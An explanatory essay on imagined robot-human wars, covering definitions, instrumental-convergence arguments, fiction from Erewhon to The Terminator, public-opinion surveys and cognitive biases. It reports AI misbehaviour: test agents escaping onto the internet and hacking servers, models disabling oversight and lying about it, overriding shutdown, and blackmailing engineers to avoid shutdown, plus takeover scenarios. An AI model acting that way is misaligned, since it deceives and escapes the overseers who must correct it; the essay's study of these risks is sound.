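# Robot-Human War and Extermination: Why People Imagine It and How Seriously to Take It

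## What a robot war would be, and how it differs from other AI disasters

A robot war is large-scale, sustained violence between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue their own goals. No such war has happened. Writers have imagined one for about a century, and computer scientists and philosophers now seriously debate whether it could happen.

The best-known version comes from the *Terminator* films. The United States hands its nuclear defences to a computer system named Skynet, which becomes self-aware. When humans try to shut it down, it fires American missiles at Russia, and Russia fires back. Three billion people die, according to the fan encyclopedia site Fandom. Skynet's machines then hunt the survivors until a human resistance defeats them in 2029.

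That story contains four claims: machines and humans have opposed goals, the machines act as one side, the conflict is violent, and everyone dies or would have died if the machines had won. Each claim can be true while the next one is false, so it helps to judge them separately.

AI systems could have goals that conflict with human goals without forming a single side. Thousands of systems could have slightly wrong goals, each wrong in a different way. They would then be at odds with one another as much as with humans, and it isn't obvious why they would band together.

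Machines could also act as one side without hurting anybody. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein sketches how AI systems might learn to organise. They might first go on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money for research, then hold collective votes, and only later set up police forces and taxes. A strike is a conflict but not a war, and Goldstein points out that most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.

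Violence doesn't have to kill everyone either. In a limited war, one side may fight only to get better terms in a settlement. Even Skynet keeps some humans alive as slave labour. Everyone could also die without any of the other three claims being true, for example through a laboratory accident with an AI-designed virus.

### The terms

An AI system is software that perceives, reasons and acts. A robot is an AI system that also controls a physical body. A robot war could involve no robots, because software can attack power grids and banks without a body.

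Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most of the work humans do, including work that needs long plans. Definitions differ in how much a system must be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it as AI that performs at human level or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Goldstein requires only that a system can replace human labour across a wide range of the economy.

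Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its makers or users want it to pursue. The difference can be very small. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a training experiment in which a software agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He also points out that a system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Nobody expects such a system to start a war, so we learn very little about how dangerous a system is from knowing only that it is misaligned. The danger also depends on how far its goals differ from the intended ones and what it can do to pursue them.

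Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans used to make, by force or without it. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a range of such outcomes, including dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. Disempowerment can happen without takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could cause humans to lose control without any AI system gaining it.

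Extermination is the deliberate killing of all or nearly all humans. Extinction is the death of all humans from any cause. A failed extermination could leave a few thousand people alive in bunkers, and humans could go extinct without anyone or anything setting out to kill them.

### What counts as a war

Goldstein defines war broadly, as "any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". This definition is harder to apply to particular cases than it sounds.

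One rogue program can be at war with humanity if it is powerful enough. Goldstein's list of possible fighters ranges from a single superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) to a union, corporation or government of different AI systems. A program that disables one hospital's computers for an afternoon is not at war, because its attack is too small and too short.

Goldstein's list also includes a swarm of identical copies, provided that the copies act in concert. Something a little like this happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, unexpectedly found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. Many machines took part in a sustained, coordinated break-in, but they attacked no people, so it was not a robot war under this definition.

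A guerrilla campaign by AI systems inside a human state also counts as a robot war. The systems might coordinate badly and still do enough damage to disrupt the government, especially if the state was already weak. Goldstein treats this as a kind of civil war, and notes that civil wars account for most wars and most war casualties today. AI systems can therefore "act as one side" with much looser coordination than Skynet's perfect chain of command.

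A strike that is over in an hour is harder to classify. Suppose AI systems disable every army's communications, kill a few hundred leaders and accept a surrender within that hour. The attack is violent, enormous and purposeful, but it isn't sustained. It is a takeover by force, more like a coup than a war. Goldstein doesn't give a minimum number of days, so some cases will be borderline. On a strict reading, Skynet's nuclear attack comes before the war, which is the decades of fighting that follow.

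If an AI system released an engineered disease that killed nearly everyone before anyone knew who had made it, that would be extermination without a war, since a war takes two sides and the humans would not have fought back. The same disease released months into a fight would be a weapon of war. Goldstein includes chemical attacks and bioterrorism among the things that AI systems of roughly human-level power could do.

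He restricts his account to "roughly human-level" AI systems, meaning those that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what other agents will do, and have about as much power as humans. Much weaker systems aren't a serious threat, and the idea of war is pointless when the systems are much stronger. He compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills, because the greater the gap in power, the less a conflict harms the stronger party. A good deal of the worry about superintelligence is therefore about extermination, or extinction as a side effect, even when people describe it as war.

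### Disasters that are not robot wars

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree to sort the large-scale harms that AI could cause by what the humans behind the technology did and expected. In some cases, nobody in particular is responsible. In others, the makers expected no great effect, expected a good one, or knew about the harm and carried on. In the rest, criminals or states meant to do harm from the start. The tree has no branch for machines that rebel, which gives some idea of how many ways AI could cause large-scale harm without a rebellion.

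The routes that people most often mix up with a robot war are these:

- Human armies may fight each other with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. However many robots take part, the goals belong to the states that sent them.
- Criminals or terrorists may use AI to hurt people on purpose. Here the system does what its user asks, and that is the trouble.
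- Accidents may happen because a system fails to work as its makers intended. Software that misjudges demand and shuts down a power grid in January could kill a lot of people while pursuing no goal against them.
- A small group of people may seize power with AI systems that obey them. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who go along with the plan, and obedient machines could fill those jobs.
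- Humans may lose control slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and keeps it apart from cases where an AI system actively undermines human oversight.

These kinds of disaster can overlap. Critch and Russell tell a story about automated companies that begin to trade mostly with each other, because human firms are too slow and too expensive to deal with. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. The companies start to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and by then people depend on them for basic needs. In the best ending, humans manage to shut the companies down and live through decades of hardship. In the worst, military-level conflict breaks out, or humanity dies before it can organise a defence. In this story, a robot war is one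 possible end to a slow loss of control, and hatred of humans plays no part in it.

### Why opposed goals need no hatred

In the *Terminator* films, the machine becomes conscious and then starts killing people. Researchers who worry about AI mostly don't assume that it will become conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's observable behavior, and makes no assumption about whether the system is conscious or has feelings.

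The usual argument starts with a much more ordinary machine than Skynet. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a shorter version of the shutdown argument, which Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew understood easily. A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on.

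The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats a well-known example of a machine that must keep running to fetch coffee. More money, computers and information would help a machine play chess, fetch coffee or cure cancer. So would stopping anyone from changing its goal. If someone reprograms a paperclip-making machine to get rid of paperclips, there will probably be fewer of them. This pattern, in which very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, is called instrumental convergence. Humans hold the off switch and most of the resources, so a conflict of interest can arise even if the machine has no ill will.

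Tarsney tries to make the idea precise by imagining a machine whose goals are drawn at random, to represent complete ignorance about them. For example, suppose a machine could end up in any of ten outcomes. Shutdown now leads to one of them, and if the machine keeps running it can choose freely among the other nine. The shutdown outcome will be the best for its goals only one time in ten, so the machine does better by staying on the other nine times.

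Developers train systems towards particular goals, however clumsily, rather than drawing goals at random, so "nine in ten" is not a forecast about a real machine. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, but that it may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents that matter most here.

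Thorstad thinks the argument is even weaker. In its standard statement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For a catastrophe, AI systems would have to be willing to permanently disempower humanity in order to gain power, and he finds no argument that shows they would be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument from convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that resistance to shutdown would lead to disaster.

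The bank robbery example seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether AI systems will have anything like Thorstad's scruples. His evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused for sensible moral reasons when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an AI system will do when it has a task and the means to carry it out. In laboratory tests described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) mentions reports of models that overrode a shutdown command, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. These setups are contrived, and the behaviour is a long way from war, but they do suggest that a model can know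 the right answer and still not act on it.

So opposed goals are a reasonable worry, though not a certainty. The argument about resources and shutdown gives much less insight into whether machines would act as one side, turn to violence, or leave anyone alive. A Skynet scenario would require all of that to go wrong together, yet it is the AI disaster that most people can describe. Experts disagree widely about how seriously to take it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find it plausible that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

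## The robot war in fiction and its hold on public opinion

The idea of machines overthrowing people is older than the computer. In 1872 the English novelist Samuel Butler published *Erewhon*, in which a traveller finds a country that has got rid of nearly all its machines. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" explain why. A local scholar had argued that machines had improved more in a thousand years than living things had in millions, and that people should stop the machines while it was still possible. He also thought people were already becoming the machines' servants, since so many spent their lives feeding and tending engines. The Erewhonians fought a long civil war over his argument, and the side that wanted to destroy the machines won.

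The only war in *Erewhon* is between humans. Samuel Butler's machines get better and people come to depend on them, but the machines don't plan anything or hurt anybody. This is much closer to a slow loss of control than to Skynet. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage in the way Butler described.

### From workers' revolt to nuclear war

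Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) turned the idea into a workers' revolt. It also gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them in huge numbers, first as cheap workers and then as soldiers. The robots organise across borders, declare humanity their enemy and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They realise too late that they wear out and that nobody who knew how to make new robots is still alive.

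All four claims in the Skynet story appear in this play, which came more than sixty years before *The Terminator*. Čapek's robots are slaves, so they also have a grievance, which later film machines often lack. An audience three or four years after the Russian Revolution would have recognized their uprising as a workers' revolution.

The American writer Isaac Asimov got tired of this plot. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots for the same reason they put handles on knives. In a 1942 story he set out his Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not harm a human or stand by while one comes to harm, it must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Most of his robot stories are about the odd things robots do while following these laws.

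Writers also found horror in robots that follow rules meant to keep people safe. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They stop people from doing anything with even a small risk of injury, and they drug or operate on anyone who is unhappy about it. Asimov wrote a story in which the machines that run the world's economy quietly push their human opponents out of important jobs. In both stories humans lose control of their future without a war, and in Williamson's the robots take control by obeying their instructions.

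*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) added a machine with a motive that AI researchers would recognise. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, has to keep the purpose of the mission secret from the crew. It starts to make mistakes, the crew discuss switching it off, and HAL kills most of them because it thinks the mission would be in danger without it. This is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. HAL has no body, and the conflict involves only one computer and a handful of astronauts.

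By this time writers had a simple way for a computer to threaten everyone on Earth, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already built the weapons. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer join forces and use their missiles to force humans to live in peace. In *The Terminator* (1984), the defence computer Skynet tries to wipe out humanity. It can begin without an army because the two superpowers have thousands of warheads aimed at each other, and it only has to start the exchange. In the 1991 sequel, released shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed, a boy asks why Skynet would attack Russia when the Russians are now friends. He is told that Russia's counterattack will destroy Skynet's enemies in America.

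The film also introduced the Terminator, a metal skeleton under human skin. It is a strange weapon for a computer with a nuclear arsenal, but newspapers have used its picture to illustrate stories about AI.

In *The Matrix* (1999), the war is over and the machines have won. They keep humans in pods as a source of power and feed them a simulated world so that the humans don't notice. The leader of the human rebels says nobody remembers which side attacked first. *The Animatrix*, a set of short films released in 2003, shows how the war began. Robots set up their own country, and its factories outcompete everyone else's. They ask to join the United Nations, but the human governments turn them away and later bomb them. It's an unusual robot war because the machines try trade and diplomacy first.

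These are only a few works, nearly all in English, and plenty of others have friendly machines. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer helps a colony of prisoners free the Moon, and one of the most popular characters in *Star Trek* is Data, an android officer. Someone who watches a lot of science fiction will see both friendly and hostile machines.

### How the films differ from what researchers describe

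In the typical film war, machines hate people and have bodies to fight in, the two sides are clear, and humans can win after a long struggle. Researchers who worry about AI disagree with most of this.

Researchers who warn about advanced AI mostly expect it to be indifferent to people, not to hate them as the machines in films do. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, said that the real risk was competence rather than malice. A very capable system would be good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals conflicted with human needs. The automated companies that Critch and Russell describe are an example.

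Robot soldiers would also be an inefficient way to kill everyone. An AI system trying to do that would have better options, such as an engineered disease, which would spread without an army to build and repair. A film about such a disease would end quickly and give the hero no enemy to fight.

The long war in *The Terminator* is harder to dismiss. Some scholars think a takeover by a very advanced AI would succeed or fail quickly, because a system that could win would wait until it could win easily, and people would switch off a system that moved too early. On this view, ragged survivors could never defeat Skynet. But the AI systems in Goldstein's account are not that powerful, and wars between roughly equal sides can go on for years. A long war is therefore plausible if the machines are about as strong as humans, but not if they are far stronger. The film doesn't settle which is true of Skynet,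 whose strength varies to suit each scene.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has himself warned about losing control of AI, has complained that films like *The Terminator* don't fit how people build AI systems now or are likely to build them soon. The complaint is fair for Skynet, which becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, but an unrealistic film isn't evidence that the underlying worry is wrong.

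### How many people know the story and believe it

It is easy to assume that the public thinks about AI mainly through *The Terminator*. The survey evidence gives only partial support for this.

The most detailed study of the question, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the UK population. The survey asked those who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots, while 42% gave a reasonable description of computers doing things like learning or making decisions. Thirty-six answers were just short expressions of anxiety, such as "scary" or "creepy".

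Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a sad film about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, though its title may have brought it to mind.

The researchers then gave people a definition of AI and showed them eight short statements about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. These were the results for each:

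| Statement, shortened | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers do more tasks and make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
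| Medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The story about machines gaining power was the third most widely known, behind the two about automation but far ahead of those about living forever or befriending a chatbot. More people were concerned about being replaced than about machines gaining power.

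Cave and colleagues called the third statement "Uprising", but respondents never saw that label. They read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention robots, fighting or deaths. Somebody could agree with that while picturing a computer that beats everyone at chess, or a bank that runs itself. So 44% had heard about powerful computers, but the share who had heard about a robot war could be higher or lower. The 30% who thought the statement likely to come true were not predicting a war.

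The researchers admit a different problem with the statement about replacement. They meant it to be about work, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, so it overlapped with the statement about preferring AI to human company. People recognise a broader statement more easily, which may explain some of automation's lead over power.

The paper's figures don't show, as it claims, that most respondents thought four of the statements were likely to come true, including the one about powerful computers. People answered on a ten-point scale, and only scores from eight to ten counted as "likely". For powerful computers, 30% gave a score that high, 16% gave a score of one to three, and more than half were in between. About one in five expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime.

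Women were less likely than men to have heard the power story (39% against 48%), and people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard it than better-off people (39% against 47%). The second gap surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate quite dull AI news with pictures of the Terminator. If the story spread mainly through those pictures, and if tabloid readers are on average less well-off, then less well-off people should have been more likely to have heard it.

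People outside Britain also think of robots. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, a 2022 paper, describes a Polish survey in which people gave their own examples of AI, most often a humanoid robot, an advanced computer or a self-driving car. All of these surveys came before ChatGPT. The share who say "robots" has very likely fallen since then, because ChatGPT has given hundreds of millions of people an example of AI with no body.

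### Newer surveys

A newer survey comes closer to asking about a robot war. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Participants rated statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn from a set of 71. The paper reports average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to +100, so a score of 68 doesn't mean that 68% of people agreed.

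| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 90.5 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 46.4 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 39.8 | 66.4 | 72.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | −24.2 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | 39.3 | 23.3 |
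| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 42.3 | 30.7 |

On average, the public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, but leaned against thinking that AI would destroy humanity. That distinction is sensible, and films rarely make it. The experts leaned against both, and were especially sure that AI would not destroy humanity. Ten years is a short time, though, and someone could reject a prediction about that period while still worrying a good deal about the next fifty.

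The public rated criminals the greatest risk, followed by AI that watches people's private lives and AI that determines warfare. More than two dozen statements, including one about AI deciding whom to hire and fire, got a higher risk score than the destruction of humanity.

Taken literally, this would mean that people fear a bad job application more than everyone dying. Across all 71 statements, the public's ratings of likelihood and risk were barely related, so the obvious explanation that people gave far-fetched statements lower risk scores is shaky. People were rating many short statements quickly, and the scores probably capture a gut reaction more than a considered ranking of disasters. The safest reading is that the destruction of humanity doesn't stand out in people's reactions as much as one might expect.

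*Charting the AI perception gap* also suggests that the public may be more worried than experts partly because it hears more negative stories. That's plausible, but the survey didn't measure which stories respondents had heard.

In the United States, the Pew Research Center has surveyed more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts. The podcast host Wiblin, introducing an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, describes public anxiety about "Terminator scenarios" alongside a worry that AI will leave children less curious, creative and able to think for themselves. In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, described by Communications of the ACM, 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. People seem to find it easier to believe that a big change will affect others than that it will affect them, and this probably applies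 to robot wars as well.

Another set of American surveys asked about AI scientists and their work. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that people's strongest concern was unintended consequences, and that opinions of the field didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI. That phrase could cover almost anything from a wrong medical diagnosis to extinction, but it describes harm that nobody intended, which is closer to what researchers worry about than an evil machine is.

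All this makes it hard to say that the robot war dominates public thinking about AI. Many people have heard of powerful machines and are uneasy about them, but when given a longer list of concerns, they tend to react more strongly to crime, surveillance and the loss of jobs. The robot war may still be the best-known story in which AI kills everyone, since few people have seen films about other ways this could happen, such as automated companies using up the oxygen.

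### Whether films and headlines change opinion

Even if everyone who fears AI has seen *The Terminator*, the film might not have caused their fear. Nervous people may like frightening films, or people who already follow technology may both watch more science fiction and have stronger opinions about AI. To test whether films affect opinion, researchers have to randomly assign what people watch.

Autonomous weapons are popularly known as "killer robots", and the coalition of charities that wants a treaty against them calls itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The name makes people think of films, which gets the campaign attention but also makes it easy for governments to reply that nobody is building Terminators. In 2017 campaigners showed diplomats a short film of their own, *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. The drones do what their human owners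 want, so the film isn't about a robot war, but it draws on some of the same fear.

Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, tested whether such films affect opinion. Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this is only a correlation, since people had chosen the films themselves. Young and Carpenter also reminded some people of popular culture before asking their opinion, and among keen viewers the link between films and opposition was stronger after the reminder. So bringing a film to mind can affect an answer given a few minutes later, but it's much less clear that watching the film years ago created the opinion.

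By contrast, researchers at the University of Delaware found that people who watch more science fiction tend to favour AI more. This is a correlation too, and it may just mean that people who like technology also like stories about it. Still, it counts against the view that science fiction mainly teaches people to fear AI. The two results can both be true, because the first is about frightening films and weapons, while the second is about science fiction and AI in general, including friendly androids.

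Cave and colleagues suggested that people who imagine AI as a robot may worry about robots with guns and overlook existing problems, such as software that treats some groups unfairly. Critics often make a similar complaint about AI researchers who warn of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people altogether, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about the harm it does now, or about its benefits.

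Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiments assigned the headlines at random. But reading a few headlines in a survey isn't like growing up with *The Terminator*. The experiments also measured worry, and people can worry about many things at once. Newspaper space, parliamentary time and research money are more limited, so catastrophe could still crowd out other subjects in the press, in parliament and in research funding.

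### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now learn from these stories too. They are trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes plots of *The Terminator*, arguments about the film, and technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns from this text how AI systems usually behave, it might copy that behavior when it has to play the part of one.

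*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, blamed this behavior mainly on internet text that shows AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) gives a similar account.

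Anthropic's evidence is mostly about how to reduce bad behaviour in AI, rather than what causes it. *Teaching Claude why* describes training Claude on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and on documents about its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude then behaved better in tests that were very different from the stories. In one comparison, this kind of training cut the bad behaviour to less than a third of its previous level.

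That result is useful, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail. Aspirin cures headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Finding the cause would require training the same model with and without the suspect text and comparing the results.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four small models trained from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than commercial models have. The researchers trained the first on ordinary internet text. For the second, they filtered out most of the text about AI, along with passages about evil non-human characters such as HAL. They trained the third on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents in which AI systems behave badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus similar documents in which AI systems behave well.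 In both cases, the added documents made up about 1% of the total.

Each model then answered thousands of questions as an AI assistant, each describing a situation and offering two choices. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The researchers wrote added documents to match some of the questions and held the others back, to check whether the models had learned anything more general. The table gives the share of bad choices.

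| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The paper's abstract calls the rise from 45% to 51% notable. It looks small to me, considering that the model was trained on an average of nearly 2,800 documents about each of those questions.

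## Why a war is easier to imagine than other disasters

Many people who have never read about AI risk can describe a robot war, but few could describe automated companies slowly using up the oxygen. Psychologists have long studied why some dangers come to mind more easily than others, but most of their experiments used words, crimes and political forecasts, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

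### Examples that come easily to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The typical guess was that a letter appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In other versions of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

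People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. For example, words that start with K, such as "kitchen", are easier to recall than words with K as the third letter, such as "lake", so people conclude that more words start with K. The shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something else makes the examples memorable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes a 1978 study in his essay *Availability*. People in the study thought murder was a more common cause of death than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. They probably thought so because they heard more about murders.

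No robot war has ever happened, so every example that comes to mind is fictional. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no real precedent, people try to think of a story that leads to it. The event seems likely if a good story comes easily and impossible if none does. They also thought that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. If so, people who have seen *The Terminator* will tend to overestimate the likelihood of a robot war and underestimate that of disasters that haven't been shown in films.

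These remarks about stories are speculation at the end of the 1973 paper, and the experiment about the letter K doesn't test them. Young and Carpenter's study of films and armed AI comes closer to testing them, but it measured opposition to the weapons, and someone can oppose a weapon without expecting it to start a war.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people in a conflict may underestimate their opponent's initiative, because their own plans come to mind more easily than the opponent's. The *Terminator* films fit this idea rather well, since the humans improvise while Skynet mostly keeps sending robots.

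### Stories that seem likelier than their own parts

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in the following year. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14%. Another group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break an average chance of 0.47%.

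The two estimates can't both be right. Every case with both an invasion and a break includes a break, so the two together can't be more likely than a break with or without an invasion. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Students also made it when they gave a higher chance to a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

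The second group in the Poland problem may have had a good reason for its higher estimate. The two groups were different people, and the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a break that the first group hadn't thought of. Perhaps the first group's estimate was too low. But this can't explain all the results. In another problem, 115 students saw two statements side by side about a man picked at random from a health survey. One was that he'd had a heart attack, and the other was that he'd had a heart attack and was over 55. A majority (58%) chose the second as more probable.

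The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors can disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. For example, people do better when asked how many men out of 100 have had heart attacks. Rephrasing the question this way is not much help with robot wars, because there is only one future, so nobody can count how many futures out of 100 include such a war.

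The Skynet story is a good candidate for this mistake. Suppose someone gives each of its four claims a probability, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Claim | Chance, if the earlier claims are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and humans have seriously opposed goals | 50% | 50% |
| The machines act as one side | 30% | 15% |
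| The conflict is violent | 40% | 6% |
| Everyone dies | 25% | 1.5% |

None of these steps is far-fetched, and even the least likely has a one in four chance, but the full story has a chance of only about one in 67. It doesn't feel that unlikely in a cinema, because each step explains the next. The attempt to shut Skynet down explains the missiles, and the missiles explain the deaths. A viewer could easily think the full story is about as likely as its least likely step. Adding robot soldiers with metal skeletons makes the story more vivid and lowers its probability further.

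The answer depends heavily on how closely the steps are connected. A pessimist might think it very likely that machines with opposed goals would unite, that united machines would attack, and that an attack would succeed. With 60% for opposed goals and 80% for each later step, the product is about 31%, some twenty times higher. The rule shows only that the full story is less likely than any of its parts, not how much less. It is also easy to abuse, since a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and treating them as unconnected.

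The 1.5% is also not the chance that AI kills everyone, since it covers only one route.

Tversky and Kahneman didn't ask their forecasters about AI. The German survey described earlier is a poor test of whether the fallacy affects judgments about AI, because its participants read one-line statements, and the fallacy is strongest when a story includes a cause. A better test would give some people only the outcome and others a full account of how the machines came to attack.

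### Dread, enemies and motives

Some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated how risky various hazards were, and also rated them on other qualities, such as whether people choose to take the risk and how well it is understood. Many of these qualities tended to go together in two groups: dread, which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to see or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard caused, the riskier people generally thought it was.

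A robot war should score highly on both. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that people tend to fear plane crashes more than heart disease, which kills far more people but does so one at a time and in different places. A war is like the plane crash, while losing control over many years is more like heart disease.

The German survey does not fit this well, since its respondents rated the destruction of humanity far from the top of the list of risks. Perhaps they felt little dread about something they thought was unlikely within ten years.

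An enemy with a motive also makes a more convincing story. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Some students judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The killing seemed more likely with the motive. Half of the students given that version ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those given the killing alone. But adding a motive can only lower the probability, because he could also have killed an employee for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

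Self-preservation gives Skynet a motive of just this kind. A slow loss of control has no equivalent, because nobody has to want it.

People may also react more strongly to intentional harm. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to wars, while road crashes killed about 42,000 Americans that year and drew no comparable response. But the attacks also happened in a single morning, on live television, so it's hard to know how much of the reaction was due to the intent.

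People find intentions in things that plainly have none. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all the students described the shapes as if they were living characters fighting and chasing each other. A chatbot's full sentences suggest intentions far more strongly than a triangle's movements do.

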